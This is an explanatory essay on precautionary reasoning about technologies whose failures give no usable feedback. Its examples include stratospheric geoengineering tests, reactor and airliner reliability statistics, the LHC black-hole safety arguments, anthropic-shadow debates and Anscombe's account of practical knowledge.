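# Precautionary reasoning when feedback from failure may be unavailable

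## How feedback from failure can be missing

Precautionary reasoning concerns whether to slow, restrict or halt a technology before anyone has shown that it does serious harm. This question rarely comes up for most technologies, because people learn what is dangerous about a machine when it fails, and engineers then trace the cause and correct the design. What they learn this way is feedback from failure. Decisions become much harder when that knowledge will not come, or will come too late to use.

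Jet engines are an example of the ordinary case, in which manufacturers can learn from failure. As the physicist Alvin Weinberg noted in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), manufacturers customarily build a full-scale prototype and work out the difficulties on it or on the early production models. This method works only if the people who see the engine fail survive and can absorb the loss. Failures must also come often enough to be counted and soon enough to matter, and the engine on the test stand must behave like the engine in service.

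### Five ways the lesson can fail to arrive

Some failures would kill everyone who might have learned from them. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere in a runaway reaction, which would have left no one to investigate the failure or build a safer bomb. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made threat to humanity's survival. Physicists now know that this outcome was impossible, but people at the time gave it some probability, and people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time.

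In other cases people survive, and may learn exactly what went wrong, but cannot fix it. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice but ended up with a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but the researchers soon published their work, and nobody can withdraw a published method. If someone later adapted it to smallpox, people might understand the mistake but be unable to undo it.

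The estimated rate of a rare failure is hard to check against experience. Weinberg gives a figure of about one catastrophic accident in ten million years of reactor operation. Checking this would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then the expected number of accidents would be one, with a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none. A catastrophe in the first few decades would suggest that the estimate was far too low, but a clean record over that period would do very little to support such a small figure.

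Harm can also come late. A large dam or reactor may stay in service for a hundred years, and Weinberg saw little sense in waiting for a prototype's weaknesses to appear before starting on the next model. By the time a weakness appears, many later structures may share it.

Lastly, a small trial may differ so much from full deployment that only full deployment would be a test. Stratospheric geoengineering is the usual example, though scientists dispute how well it fits.

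### Can anyone test geoengineering?

One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray sulphur dioxide or similar material into the stratosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Mathur reported in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (2026) that nobody had yet deployed the technique on a scale that could have this effect. In 2010 a group of climate scientists argued that nobody could test it without implementing it at full scale.

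One argument is that a small trial of spraying sulphate to cool the climate could not test how the particles would grow in a lasting programme. Aircraft could test the nozzles and measure the droplets that form in clean air over the first minutes or hours. But a lasting programme would spray into air that already held sulphate, and theory predicts that the new material would make the existing particles grow. Larger particles cool less, so the programme would need more material than the trial had suggested.

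Ordinary climate variation can also hide the effects of a small test of injecting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put 20 million tonnes there and cooled the planet by about half a degree. Eruptions that released 1.5 and 2 million tonnes in 2008 and 2009 had no effect on the climate that anyone could distinguish from ordinary variation. A clear signal would take something like 5 million tonnes a year for a decade or so, and an experiment on that scale is hard to distinguish from deployment. In climate models, injections of that size also weaken the summer rains of Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than two billion people.

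MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, checked the claim quantitatively. In a climate model, they varied the sun's brightness in cycles of 2 to 64 years and measured how much of the change in temperature and rainfall followed the cycle. Turning an intervention on and off makes its effect easier to detect, so a test weaker than full deployment can still be informative. They found that a ten-year test, at about a tenth of the change in the planet's energy balance caused by doubling carbon dioxide, could show with 90 per cent confidence that the true temperature response is no more than 1.5 °C above the estimate.

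This result is real, but the bound is loose, given that the same model warms by 2.2 °C as carbon dioxide doubles. An estimate accurate to within 25 per cent would take several decades, even with a considerably stronger test. Slow effects, such as those of changing ocean circulation, would not show up in a short test. Rainfall results could mislead, because the change in rainfall over India for each degree of temperature change was about six times larger on a 2-year cycle than on a 64-year one. MacMynowski and colleagues also dimmed the model's sun directly, so they did not address the problem of growing particles. They accept that "sub-scale deployment" would accurately describe such a test.

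Most actual and proposed experiments are far below this level. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, puts small outdoor releases at between a kilogram and a tonne, and intermediate ones at up to 1,000 tonnes. Even the upper figure is one two-thousandth of the amount released by the 2009 eruption that had no measurable effect on the climate. Such experiments can still provide information about droplets and mixing. In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) identify six plausible experiments for the stratosphere and object to sorting them simply into small and large.

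In its *SAI Research Roadmap*, a staged research plan for stratospheric aerosol injection, Reflective estimates that small outdoor experiments could reduce the uncertainty over cooling by about 25 per cent, and studies of how the aerosol spreads around the globe by about 66 per cent. In the last stage, researchers would check the predictions against observed effects "as cooling begins".

So the 2010 claim was too strong, since partial tests can narrow some of the uncertainty. A more limited version seems to hold. Nobody can observe the long-run effect on a region's rainfall until the cooling has gone on for a long time, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that even detecting the effect on surface temperature with confidence might take decades. Stopping the cooling at that point would return the climate to roughly its untreated state within one or two decades,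 and the rapid warming would probably do serious damage if the cooling had been substantial.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The terms risk, uncertainty and ignorance help to describe what people lack when feedback is missing. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and have reliable probabilities for them, as with a fair die. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but lack reliable probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not even know all the possible outcomes.

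Weinberg's reactor involves more than one of these. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophe by drawing accident trees, in which each branch begins with the failure of a component, and combining the failure rates along each branch. Many of those rates come from tests of actual transistors, ion chambers and control-rod bearings, so this part of the calculation concerns risk. But Weinberg points out that there is no proof that the engineers have identified every way the reactor could fail. The total leaves out any sequence of failures that nobody has thought of, however likely it is. The final figure of one in ten million is therefore expressed as a risk, though it also involves some ignorance.

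People ordinarily get out of this position through feedback from failure. An accident reveals a sequence that was missing from the tree, and after enough accidents, their frequency can replace a guess. Without accidents, both kinds of correction have to come from another source, such as reliability testing of the parts.

### Weinberg's trans-science

Weinberg proposed the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. He applied it to predictions about individual people, who vary too much, and to judgements about which research is most worth doing, which depend on values. The cases that matter most here are those where an experiment is possible in principle but would be far too large to carry out. His main example was the effect of low doses of radiation.

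Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose to the public of about 150 millirems, which for X-rays is close to 0.15 roentgens. If the effect is proportional to the dose, this adds 0.15/30, or 0.5 per cent, to the mutation rate. Weinberg stated that detecting such an increase directly would require about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at the 60 per cent level.

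Weinberg's two figures are consistent with each other. If an experiment compares two groups of *N* mice, one of them irradiated, and radiation raises the share of mice with a new mutation from *m* to *m*(1 + *e*), the expected difference between the groups is *Nme*. The scatter due to chance is about √(2*Nm*). For the difference to reach *z* times the scatter, *N* must be at least 2*z*²/(*me*²). In a one-sided test, *z* is 1.645 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.253 at 60 per cent, so the larger experiment should need about 42 times as many mice as the smaller, close to the ratio of 41 between Weinberg's figures.

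Because *e*² is in the denominator, detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many animals. If anything, 8 billion is on the low side, because by this calculation an experiment of that size would still miss a real effect of half a per cent about half the time.

Weinberg added in a footnote that some indirect evidence suggested the effect of low-dose X-rays grows with the square of the dose. In that case, the increase at 150 millirems would be 200 times smaller, and the experiment would have to be 40,000 times larger. The experimenter would therefore need to know roughly what the answer was before planning the experiment.

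More than forty years later, the question was still open. Mossman (2014), in *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection*, reported that two US regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still assumed that harm is proportional to dose because they considered other theories no more plausible. Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016), in *Epidemiology Without Biology*, described the same assumption as "without empirical foundation".

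A trans-scientific question can later become one that science can answer. Weinberg supposed that many problems in social science had been out of reach only because they took too much labor, until large computers arrived. But his point that no experiment can prove something harmless holds whatever the technology. However large the experiment, an experimenter who finds no effect can conclude only that there is probably none, or that it is too small for that experiment to detect.

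### Why high stakes and low probability are different matters

Missing feedback, high stakes and low probability can each occur without the others. The stakes were very high at Chernobyl and at Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands, yet Bostrom lists both among the disasters that people have learned to manage by trial and error. A fault that affects one battery in a million is improbable, but a manufacturer that sells a hundred million batteries will receive reports of it. The seal on a time capsule gives no feedback for a century, but its failure would do little harm. Harm can also be likely when feedback is missing. If the climate models are right, large sulphate injections would probably weaken monsoons, and the full effect would still be unobservable beforehand.

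Bostrom measures the size of a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect each of them, and how probable it is. The measure does not include whether anyone could learn from the event, but the most severe outcomes would also prevent learning. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Of such risks he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He therefore considers it unworkable to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience, and argues that people must instead rely on foresight and be willing to pay for prevention.

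Bostrom's statement is true of extinction almost by definition. It is a little less obvious for what he calls "crunches", in which human life goes on but its development is permanently thwarted. The survivors of a crunch might learn a great deal but would have nothing left to apply it to. The statement also covers only the terminal failure. The same technology may fail in smaller ways first, and how much people can learn from those failures about the large one will vary from case to case. The statement also leaves open how probable a threat must be before prevention is worthwhile, and most of the disagreement about the precautionary principle is over that question.

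Weinberg encountered a practical case of this problem when the United States was debating the supersonic airliner. He thought the link between sunlight and skin cancer was well established, but the effect of the engines' exhaust on the ozone layer was more doubtful. He suggested that formal hearings, with experts arguing on opposite sides, might help clarify that effect. He left the decision whether to build the aircraft on the existing evidence to politics. In general, someone must decide whether to go ahead before the observation that would settle the matter is available.

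## What can be known before the failure has been seen

If nobody has seen a technology fail, the simplest evidence of its safety is how long it has run without failing. With a few assumptions, statisticians can calculate how strong a safety claim that record supports, and it is usually much weaker than people expect. Engineers who need to make a stronger claim have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of the parts, experience with similar machines or arguments from physics.

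### What a clean record proves

If a machine has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run without failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. Because *e*⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After a hundred trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

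The same rule works for hours of operation. An American requirement for airliners is that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The requirement is not excessive, though. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

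Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a machine is to keep working after a test without failures. They used a Bayesian method, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate *λ* and revises it after the test. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they treated all values of *λ* as equally plausible at the start. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability density for *λ* is *t*₀ times *e* to the power −*λt*₀. The chance of surviving another *t* hours at a given rate is *e* to the power −*λt*, and averaging this over that density gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

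When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million hours is about one in a thousand. The same density gives the rule of three again, since the probability that *λ* exceeds 3/*t*₀ is *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent.

An observer with good reasons for confidence could start from a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how favourable that belief would have to be for someone to conclude, after testing a program for 1,000 hours, that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer would need to put the chance at 46 per cent before the test. Nearly all of the final confidence would come from the starting belief, so the reasons for that belief matter much more than the test.

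Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive as a program improves. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

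A manufacturer might point to its good record with earlier products. If its methods have produced *n* sufficiently reliable products in *n* attempts, and the observer initially knows nothing about those methods, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will not be reliable enough. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

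Cheaper computing has since made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and said that this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks its results are trustworthy. They also said that the lowest failure probability anyone can support depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it, rejecting a common reading of their earlier work that no one can ever support a probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. But the requirements had become stricter without a matching improvement in the evidence. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, while the requirement for the proposed British version of the EPR, a newer design, was one in a billion.

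### Multiplying the reliability of parts

Since nobody can test for billions of hours, engineers calculate the reliability of a system from that of its parts. They rely heavily on redundancy, which means including a second part that can do the work if the first one fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Redundancy makes machines more reliable, and it also lets engineers claim levels of reliability they could not demonstrate in a laboratory.

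Suppose a part has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. By the rule of three, testers can support this figure with about 30,000 trials without a failure. If two such parts work side by side and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001. Supporting that figure by testing the pair would take 300 million trials without a failure, so multiplying the two probabilities avoids most of the testing.

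The result depends heavily on the assumption that the parts fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of each part's failures have a common cause that disables both parts. The chance that both fail is then about 0.01 × 0.0001, or 0.000001, which is a hundred times the figure for independent parts. Adding a third or fourth part would hardly help if the common cause disabled those too. Engineers would also need evidence for the 1 per cent, but they rarely see two parts fail together.

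Some causes that make redundant parts fail together are hard to foresee. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, although the aircraft could fly on one. The crew restarted the engines after losing height and leaving the cloud. Until then, the industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer was identical and had shut down for the same reason.

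Designers can try to avoid this by making the two parts different. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that using different versions of a program together is somewhat more reliable than using a single version. But the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed in 1993 showed a much smaller gain than independent failures would give. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

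Extra parts can even make a machine more dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent. With four, losing every engine is much less likely, but an explosion is more likely, and the chance of disaster rises to 3.9 per cent. The rates are deliberately absurd, but Boeing used similar reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

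Regulators can limit how much reliability they will accept based on a calculation. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety than this had to get it from separate protective mechanisms.

### Why jetliners are reliable

Despite these limits, airliners appear to be about as reliable as required. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer uses the frequency of accidents caused by technical failures to estimate that airliners' critical systems have a mean time to failure of more than a billion hours. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that tests and models could not have produced this record by themselves.

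His main reason is what he calls the problem of relevance. A test is informative about service only if it resembles service in the ways that matter, and engineers have to judge what those are. For example, they may show that an engine can swallow a four-pound bird, but an aircraft may meet a twenty-pound swan. A rough resemblance is enough for modest levels of reliability. A system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours has to cope with conditions that arise about that often, and each tenfold improvement means allowing for conditions ten times rarer. If the system is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, a very small difference between the test and the world could matter, and engineers may not know that the difference exists.

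Downer attributes the airliner's success to manufacturers' learning from failures over several decades, which he calls "recursive practice". They calculated what they could, investigated accidents and near misses to find what the calculations had left out, and corrected the next aircraft accordingly.

The Aloha Airlines accident of 1988 shows what this kind of learning can add. Boeing had divided the skin of the 737 into panels about ten inches square, with straps around them to redirect any crack. Engineers expected a tear to open a flap in one panel and release the cabin pressure safely, and the design allowed for a crack that crossed two panels. Instead, an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage came off in flight, and a flight attendant died. Corrosion and metal fatigue had weakened the structure in a way the engineers' model did not capture. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls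 this an "epistemic accident", one that results from a reasonable, well-supported belief that turns out to be false. Downer thinks such accidents are unavoidable and more common in innovative designs, but he also thinks engineers can learn from them.

Lessons from one aircraft help with the next only if the two are alike. Downer therefore gives equal weight to "design stability", the industry's long-standing reluctance to adopt new materials and layouts even when they promised large commercial advantages. Littlewood and Strigini had described a similar way to achieve high reliability, in which designers make small changes and leave each in service long enough to establish a convincing record. They warned that this approach can fail even for ordinary machinery, since strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to another part that was not designed to bear it.

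Design stability depends on judgement. A regulator can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but cannot define the boundary between them precisely. Much of the skill involved is know-how, which a company can lose. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, apparently because of missing bolts, Downer took it as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had declined, though he cautioned against drawing large conclusions from a small sample.

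### Why the record does not carry over to reactors

Nuclear engineers use the same kinds of tests and calculations as aircraft engineers, but they have had far fewer chances to correct them. Weinberg showed how long it would take to check a reactor's accident rate against experience, and Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, add that the variety of reactor designs makes useful data even scarcer. The industry also has to establish that a reactor is safe before switching it on, and it could not accept a long series of meltdowns in order to learn from them.

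Their main example is the AP1000, a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse. The company calculates that its core would melt once in about 2.4 million years of operation. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about seven million reactor-years without a meltdown.

The AP1000 also cools itself differently from earlier reactors in an emergency. Older designs use pumps that need electricity, which the flooded generators at Fukushima could not supply. In the AP1000, water runs down from a tank in the roof onto the steel vessel around the reactor, and the heat draws cooling air through openings in the concrete building outside. This can work for about three days without power. The change probably makes the reactor safer, but it also makes that safety harder to establish, because it gives up decades of experience with the older systems.

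Engineers inside the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed about how to assess the concrete building, which consists of factory-made modules. One type of module failed a standard test of how far it could bend without breaking. The Commission replied that the test did not suit a "first of a kind design". John Ma, a structural engineer on its staff, answered that novelty was a reason for more caution. Westinghouse lacked the facilities for a second test, so it used computer simulations with conservative margins. Ma objected that nobody could tell which margins were conservative without the understanding that the test should have provided. The Commission approved the design. The two sides disagreed about whether the evidence was relevant, and no result available to them would have settled that.

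### What engineers could reply

In *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, a blog post answering an earlier paper by Downer, Collins (2022) argues that nuclear engineering has no special problem. He says that whenever a bridge, dam or aircraft fails, the engineers' assurance that it was safe also proves wrong. Society responds by improving the design and carrying on, and Collins says that the nuclear industry has done the same after its accidents. He notes that 1,645 dams have failed in the United States since 1848, and that a group of dam failures in China in 1975 killed an estimated 230,000 people, far more than any reactor accident. In his view, whether a risk is acceptable always depends on the benefits.

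Collins is right that if uncertain safety figures were enough to rule out reactors, they would rule out many dams too. But reactor engineers have far fewer failures to learn from. A country with 1,645 dam failures can count them, sort them by cause and see whether new practices reduce the number. Collins lists four undisputed cases of core destruction at reactor sites in 65 years. He also accepts that experience implies more than one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, over a hundred times the rate that designers claim for new reactors.

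The less a new reactor resembles older ones, the weaker their record is as evidence about its safety. An engineer might therefore discount the earlier accidents, with some justification, especially if the new design removes the cause of one of them. But the older reactors' years of safe operation must then be discounted too.

Downer and Ramana go further and argue that reactors, whose reliability is unknowable, are also likely to be unreliable, because preventing a failure requires the same knowledge as predicting it. This seems too strong. A thick wall may protect against hazards that its designer never considered, so a reactor could be much safer than anyone can prove. Littlewood and Strigini more carefully say that engineers might achieve extremely high reliability but would not know it until after a great deal of use. That is enough to undermine the precise figures, but it does not show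 that the reactor is dangerous.

### The collider and the cosmic rays

Some machines have no service record, and testing their parts would not show whether they are safe. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought that the collider would make no black holes, and that any it did make would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Because nobody had observed this evaporation, CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, added an argument that did not rely on it.

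The argument uses cosmic rays as a natural analogue. These are particles from space, and some have far more energy than any accelerator can give. When a proton of energy *E* strikes another at rest, the energy available in the collision is about √(2*Emc*²), where *mc*² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electronvolts. The collider's beams meet head-on with a planned total of 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray matches this if *E* is about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and particles at or above this energy have struck the Earth throughout its history. The group estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's planned programmes on Earth without destroying it.

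If the only evidence is that 100,000 programmes have passed without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance that the next one causes a disaster, which is uncomfortably high when the whole planet is at stake. Counting collisions with the Sun and other stars makes the bound far smaller.

But the products of a cosmic-ray collision keep moving at close to the speed of light, so a black hole without electric charge might pass through the Earth. In the collider, the momentum of the two beams roughly cancels, and a black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays might therefore not be evidence that a trapped black hole would be harmless.

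The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008) by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. In some of the theories they considered, a trapped black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would outlast the Sun. In the others, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed very old dense stars that astronomers can still see. Either way, the collider would pose no threat. The reasoning depends on, among other things, how black holes take in matter, what the highest-energy cosmic rays consist of and whether a star's magnetic field keeps them out.

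### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

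P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

Suppose that a safety argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in ten thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about a hundred times the figure the argument gives. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. Reducing the total substantially would require more confidence that the argument is sound, or a separate reason to think that the disaster would not happen even if the argument were flawed.

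Ord and his co-authors distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculation. Experts in a well-funded field can make these mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, mainly because lithium-7, which they had treated as almost inert, took part in the reaction.

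Littlewood and Strigini had used the same reasoning for machines. They suggested estimating the probability that a design assumption holds and, to be conservative, assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption is false, which sets P(*X*|not *A*) to 1. This can work when engineers can test the assumption on individual components. For the collider, it would turn a one-in-a-thousand doubt about a physics paper into a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of the world. That is clearly too pessimistic, because a flaw in a proof that something is safe is not evidence that it is deadly.

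The formula therefore requires a value for P(*X*|not *A*), which is difficult to choose. Nobody has a frequency for it, and reasonable estimates may differ by many factors of ten. A defender of the collider could say the figure should be tiny because black holes of this kind were improbable before anyone wrote a safety report. A critic could reply that this judgement relies on the same physics that might be mistaken.

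Several arguments are better than one, but as with redundant parts, how much better depends on whether they fail independently. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million only if their flaws are independent. The Hawking and white-dwarf arguments rest on fairly different physics, which strengthens the collider case, but both assume a good deal of accepted theory about gravity.

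### Whether survival is evidence of safety

The Earth has survived years of collider operation and a long exposure to cosmic rays, but nobody could have recorded its destruction by either. Some philosophers therefore think its survival is weak evidence of safety, or no evidence at all. Observations of white dwarfs don't have this problem, because astronomers would still be alive to notice if distant stars had disappeared.

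*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the frequency of disasters that tend to kill all observers. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability *c* of happening in some period, and that observers have a probability *s* of surviving it or later re-emerging. Among possible histories that contain observers at the end of the period, the fraction with a catastrophe is *cs*/(1 − *c* + *cs*). If *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, the catastrophe happens half the time, but only one in eleven of the histories with observers at the end contains it. As *s* approaches zero, so does this fraction, even if the catastrophe is very likely.

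Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?*, used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence that would not have this bias. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If this were common, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth's formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, would then be surprisingly late. From the estimated ages of planets, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less often than about once in a billion years.

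Cosmic rays produce the same kind of collisions as the collider, and far more often, so an upper limit on the rate of natural disasters also limits the risk from the collider. This reasoning does not apply to a technology that does something with no natural equivalent.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record has this bias. To see why, suppose that *s* is still 0.1 and that someone who is unsure whether *c* is 0.5 or 0.01 finds no catastrophe in the record. Given survival, the chance of a clean record is 0.91 if *c* is 0.5 and 0.999 if *c* is 0.01, so the record hardly favours either hypothesis. But survival itself was less likely if *c* is 0.5, at 0.55 against 0.991. Multiplying the two figures for each hypothesis gives 0.5 and 0.99, the ordinary chances that no catastrophe happens. Survivors can take their survival for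 granted when they examine the record, provided they have already counted that survival as evidence for the lower risk.

A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie supports this view. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, because he would have been dead, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

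The case for the shadow is stronger if the universe is so large that observers survive somewhere on either hypothesis, because the fact that someone survived would then be no surprise. Whether a particular person should still treat her own survival as evidence depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. On one approach, she should favour hypotheses on which more people are in her position, and her survival then counts as evidence in the ordinary way. On another, she should reason as though she were a random one of the observers who exist, and the clean record is then almost no evidence.

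This disagreement makes a large difference for old natural risks but much less for recent technologies. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so if survival counts as ordinary evidence, the rule of three limits the natural risk of extinction to about one in 100,000 a year. Eighty years without a disaster from a recent technology would be consistent with a yearly risk of almost 4 per cent, even if there were no anthropic shadow.

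## Practical knowledge and observational knowledge

Tests, service records and arguments from physics help people find out what a machine is like. Anyone considering a halt also wants to know whether someone will build the machine. For some people, the answer depends partly on what they decide. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) argued that people know their own intentional actions in a different way from other events. Her distinction helps separate the forecast from the decision in a claim about a technology's future.

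### The shopping list and the detective

Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they are used differently. If the man's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change it. The man's mistake is of the same kind whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him, because an intention and an order both set a standard that an action can fail to meet.

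She limited this to cases where the mismatch is the only mistake. A man who sets out for butter in a town that has none has also misjudged the facts.

Later philosophers described the contrast as one of "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) uses the phrase for her example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* objects that she was comparing two ways of knowing the same thing, not two mental states. On that reading, someone who has decided not to build a machine may have knowledge about the future, not just a desire about it.

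### Knowing without looking

Anscombe classed practical knowledge as a kind of "knowledge without observation". Her first example of this wider class is that people usually know the position of their limbs without relying on any sign, such as a tingle in a bent knee. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces the example to Anscombe's teacher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Anscombe counted it as knowledge because people can be wrong about where their limbs are, so knowing differs from merely thinking that one knows. But Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, considers the example a poor guide to practical knowledge, since a person's awareness that her knee is bent does not make it bent.

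A better example is a director who builds a house purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. He has to settle every detail in the right order, and if the workers obey him, he can say what the house is like. He knows this from the orders that produced the house, not from observing it. Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands".

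The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action explains Anscombe's view as treating practical knowledge as a formal cause, meaning whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A man who moves his arm up and down at a pump may be filling a tank or beating out a rhythm. If he is filling the tank intentionally, that is partly because he understands himself to be filling it. Philosophers disagree about whether Anscombe also thought that practical knowledge makes things happen as a push does.

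One objection is that the director knows only what the house is like *if* the workers have obeyed. Anscombe answered with a simpler case, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If someone asks what she is writing, she can answer without adding "if my intention is getting executed". In *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, Özaltun (2016) argues that adding this condition would make the agent a bystander who imagines an outcome and waits to see whether it happens.

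If the chalk fails to mark the board, then on Özaltun's reading the writer does not know what she is writing, because she is not writing anything. On this reading, she has failed to carry out the action but has not misread any evidence. Other philosophers hold that she knows only her intention, or what she is trying to do.

The objection seems stronger against the director than against the writer. A real director who had heard nothing from the site for a year would be reckless to describe the house to a buyer, and Anscombe admitted that her case was very improbable. In any large project, the people in charge know what they have ordered, but they have to observe a great deal to know what the workers have done.

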